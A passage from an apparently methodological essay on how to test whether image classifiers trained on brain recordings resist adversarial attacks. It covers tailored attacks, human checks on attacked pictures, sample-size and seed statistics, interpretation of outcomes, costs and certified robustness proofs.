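### A tailored attack for each kind of training

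The test team would then design an adaptive attack for each training method, using the code, weights and training data. An attack can be much more effective when the attacker knows the defence. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences that clean up pictures of web-shop pages before an AI agent reads them. JPEG compression left 40.0% accuracy when the attacker didn't know about it and 8.3% when the attacker did. Both figures are rough because the test used only 60 pages, but their 95% intervals don't overlap.

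Before designing an attack, the team should write down why the defence might fail, as Tramèr and colleagues did for each of the thirteen defences they evaluated. For the brain-trained networks, one possible reason is that the predictor of brain responses is easy to fool. An attacker could then look for image changes that alter the predicted responses and check whether the network's features also change.

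A team that expects brain training to fail might also try harder to break it. To limit this bias, the team would spend equal time attacking the networks from each training method, run every attack on all 40 networks, and keep the worst result for each picture. It should also tailor an attack to the adversarially trained networks, because *Auto-ART* describes evidence that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some settings.

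AI agents could do part of this work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the papers and code for published defences and asked them to write attacks. In the paper's conference version, the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of simplified practice defences but only 37% of defences from real research code. Those agents used 2025 models, and newer ones probably do better. Anyone can verify a successful attack by running the network on the attacked pictures, but an agent's failure to find one is much weaker evidence that the defence is robust.

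The team that trained the models would have to release working code and weights. When Athalye and colleagues attacked the 2018 defences, they spent five times longer rebuilding them than testing them. *AutoAdvExBench* found 211 papers with suitable defences and public code, but the code ran for only 46 of them.

### Asking people what the attacked pictures show

Some successful attacks will have changed the object itself, so the network's new answer is not a mistake. Only people can judge which attacks did this. Yang and Zhou treat human judgement as a separate level of evidence from recognition by another model. Their own results go only as far as recognition by a model, so they make no claim about what people see.

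Participants would see each attacked picture with no time limit, choose between the original category, the network's answer, both and neither, and report their confidence. The last two options matter because many photographs contain several objects and a forced choice between two labels rewards guessing. The test team would mix in unaltered photographs, plus pictures blended with 25%, 50% or 75% of a photograph from another category, much like the controls Yang and Zhou gave their classifiers. If people do not switch categories as the blend gets stronger, the task isn't measuring what they see.

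Reznik and colleagues provide a workable set of quality checks. They used a pilot study to set a rule for excluding participants, based on very fast answers, failed attention checks, inconsistent answers to repeated pictures and long runs of the same response. The rule excluded 4 of 64 participants. A study of recolouring attacks also needs a colour vision test. In one experiment in *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), 17 of the 128 people invited failed such a test, some probably through inattention, although all had reported normal colour vision.

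*SCOOTER* measures whether people can tell that a picture has been altered. Its 346 participants noticed the changes made by all six attacks it tested. But a visible change doesn't make an attack invalid if people still recognise the object, so the label they choose is the better test of validity.

The scoring of invalid pictures can matter as much as the training method. Bartoldson and colleagues attacked 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, and their best network misclassified 2,629 of them. After three team members and GPT-4 had labelled those pictures, the researchers judged 727 to be invalid. The same results then give three scores:

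| Treatment of the 727 invalid pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Count them as the network's errors | 73.7% |
| Leave them out | 79.5% |
| Count them as failed attacks | 81.0% |

None of these is quite right. Where an attack turned a dog into a cat, a smaller change might have fooled the network while leaving the dog recognisable. The test team should attack those pictures again with smaller changes, and count an error only if one of them fools the network and leaves the object recognisable. Until then, the team should report the result as a range from 73.7% to 81.0%.

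The human check could reveal an advantage that raw scores don't show. If attacks on brain-trained networks really do alter what people see, more of those networks' errors will turn out to be invalid. The experiment should also check for the opposite failure, in which a picture changes greatly but the network keeps its label. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies such pictures and leaves open whether robustness to small changes carries over to them. Participants should therefore see some heavily altered pictures that the network supposedly got right. If people can no longer see the object, the network was wrong to keep its label.

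Using an AI judge instead of people would be cheaper but risky. On the pictures that fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' network, GPT-4 chose the original label 44% of the time, while the three people averaged about 64%. In the *SCOOTER* study, GPT-4o rated only 29% of one attack's pictures as altered. Newer models may be much better, but the test team would have to compare them with people before relying on them.

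### How many pictures and how many networks?

The 100 categories have 5,000 ImageNet validation pictures between them, but many studies attack only 1,000. With $n$ pictures and a robust accuracy of $p$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.015$$

for a network that scores 40%, or about 1.5 percentage points. For the difference between two such networks tested on separate sets of pictures, the standard error is about 2.2 points, and the 95% interval is about ±4.3 points. A network that scores 44% may then be no better than one that scores 40%.

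Testing both networks on the same pictures helps, because pictures that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. If $b$ is the share that only one network classifies correctly, and $c$ the share that only the other does, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If the better network alone is right on 12% of pictures and the other alone is right on 8%, pairing narrows the interval around their 4-point gap to ±2.8 points, which excludes zero. Pairing helps less if the networks make very different mistakes. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on 48% of pictures, and pairing would not narrow the interval.

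That interval applies only to those two particular networks, however. A claim about brain training has to allow for the luck of each training run. If robust accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is an assumption and not a measurement, the approximate intervals are:

| Comparison | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Two networks, separate sets of 1,000 pictures | ±4.3 points |
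| Two networks, the same 1,000 pictures | ±2.8 points |
| Two training methods, one seed each, 1,000 pictures | ±5.0 points |
| Two training methods, five seeds each, 1,000 pictures | ±3.3 points |
| Two training methods, five seeds each, 5,000 pictures | ±2.2 points |

The intervals in the last three rows should be somewhat wider in practice, because a few seeds give only a rough estimate of how much training runs vary. With five seeds per method, the interval would still be about ±1.9 points even with unlimited pictures, so after 5,000 pictures, adding seeds helps more than adding pictures.

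Pictures are not fully independent either, since a network that misclassifies one llama will probably misclassify others. To account for this, Yang and Zhou repeatedly drew whole categories at random and recalculated their results each time. The new experiment should do the same, and should name a few main comparisons in advance, because among dozens of attacks and budgets some differences will look convincing by chance. With four main comparisons and a standard correction, the interval widens from ±2.2 points to about ±2.8. The experiment would then have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 4 points.

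The experiment may miss a real gain, so the researchers should decide beforehand what gain would be worth having, say 5 points. A measured gain of 1 point, with an interval from −1.8 to 3.8, would rule out a gain that large. A measured gain of 4 points, with an equally wide interval, would show that brain training helps but leave open whether it helps enough. If the threshold comes from data, it needs checking too. Yang and Zhou set theirs at 5.37 on their own scale, but a second sample put it at 4.65. Three of their best results passed the lower value and failed the higher one, so they called them inconclusive.

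### What each result would mean

Brain-trained networks would need to beat both sham groups, not just the ordinary networks, for the brain data to deserve the credit. The conclusion then depends on which tests they win:

| Where the brain-trained networks win | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Corruptions and natural shifts only | The gain extends to new images but gives no protection against an attacker |
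| Norm-limited attacks only | The networks are more stable close to each photograph, and the gain stops there |
| Held-out families too, but not tailored attacks | The protection is broad against ready-made attacks, or those attacks searched badly |
| Everything, including tailored attacks | Human alignment gives robustness that generalises across the tested attacks |

If brain training improved robustness only to norm-limited attacks, that would still be a gain on unseen attacks, because the training uses no attacks. But it would undermine the explanation that the networks are robust because they use the same features as people. Networks that did so should also be able to handle a change of colour or a light snowfall.

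If the brain-trained networks lost their advantage only under tailored attacks, brain training would have made the weaknesses harder to find without removing them. For example, ready-made attacks might leave the brain-trained networks with 40% accuracy and the non-human sham networks with 34%, while tailored attacks reduce both to 10%. If tailored attacks reduced the scores to 25% and 19% instead, the 6-point advantage would have survived, although both kinds of network would be less robust than they had looked under the ready-made attacks.

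If the sham groups' non-human target protects as well as the brain target in every test, engineers can make networks just as robust without brain recordings. If the results are unclear, comparing the three strengths would help, because a gain that appears only at the middle strength is more likely to be luck than one that rises steadily with strength.

For practical use, the most important comparison may be between the group given both brain and adversarial training and the group given only adversarial training. Brain training could protect less well than adversarial training against every norm-limited attack and still be useful if adding it to adversarial training improved accuracy under the held-out attack families.

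### Cost, untried attacks and proofs

The human check would be a small part of the cost. Reznik and colleagues paid participants $12 an hour for sessions of about 20 minutes, in which each person judged 168 pictures for the main analysis. At that rate, checking 400 successful attacks for each of the eight groups in each of the four main tests, with ten judgements per picture, would take about 760 participants and $3,000 before platform fees. A sample of 400 would estimate the correction to within about 1.8 percentage points if a network got 60% of pictures wrong and 10% of those errors were invalid.

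The experiment would need a lot of computing. Square Attack alone may query a network 5,000 times per picture, or a billion times for 5,000 pictures and 40 networks. That takes about as much computing as training all 40 networks in the ordinary way for 90 passes through the data. Skipping pictures on which another attack has already succeeded would save a lot of it. A smaller laboratory could keep only the ordinary, strong-brain and non-human groups. Those 15 networks would still be enough to answer the main question about brain data, but not to show whether brain training improves on adversarial training or adds to it.

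A harder objection is that any list of attacks is finite. Suppose brain training gains an average of 5 points across the eight held-out families, with a standard deviation of 8 points between families. The 95% interval for the average gain over all similar families is then about 5 ± 6.7 points, which includes zero. Testing more pictures would not narrow it, but testing twenty families would narrow it to about ±3.7. This calculation treats the families as a random sample of possible attacks. Real attackers will choose whichever attack works, so the worst result among the families deserves as much attention as the average.

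Failed attacks can't prove that a network is safe, because a better attack might still succeed. For some networks, researchers can prove that no change within a stated budget alters the answer for a given picture. If such proofs cover 20% of the test pictures and the best attack leaves 40% correct, the true robust accuracy is between 20% and 40%. Networks usually have to be designed for these proofs, and Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that the proofs often guaranteed far less robustness than attacks suggested. A ResNet-50 trained on brain recordings was not designed for them, so its lower limit might well be zero.

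A proof also covers only the norm it states, so a proof for ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 doesn't cover snow or a sticker. It doesn't show that the guaranteed answer is right, either. Tramèr and colleagues tested a provably robust digit classifier on digits that an automated attack had altered within the proven limit. The classifier agreed with people on only 60% of them, because some of the changes had made people read a different number.
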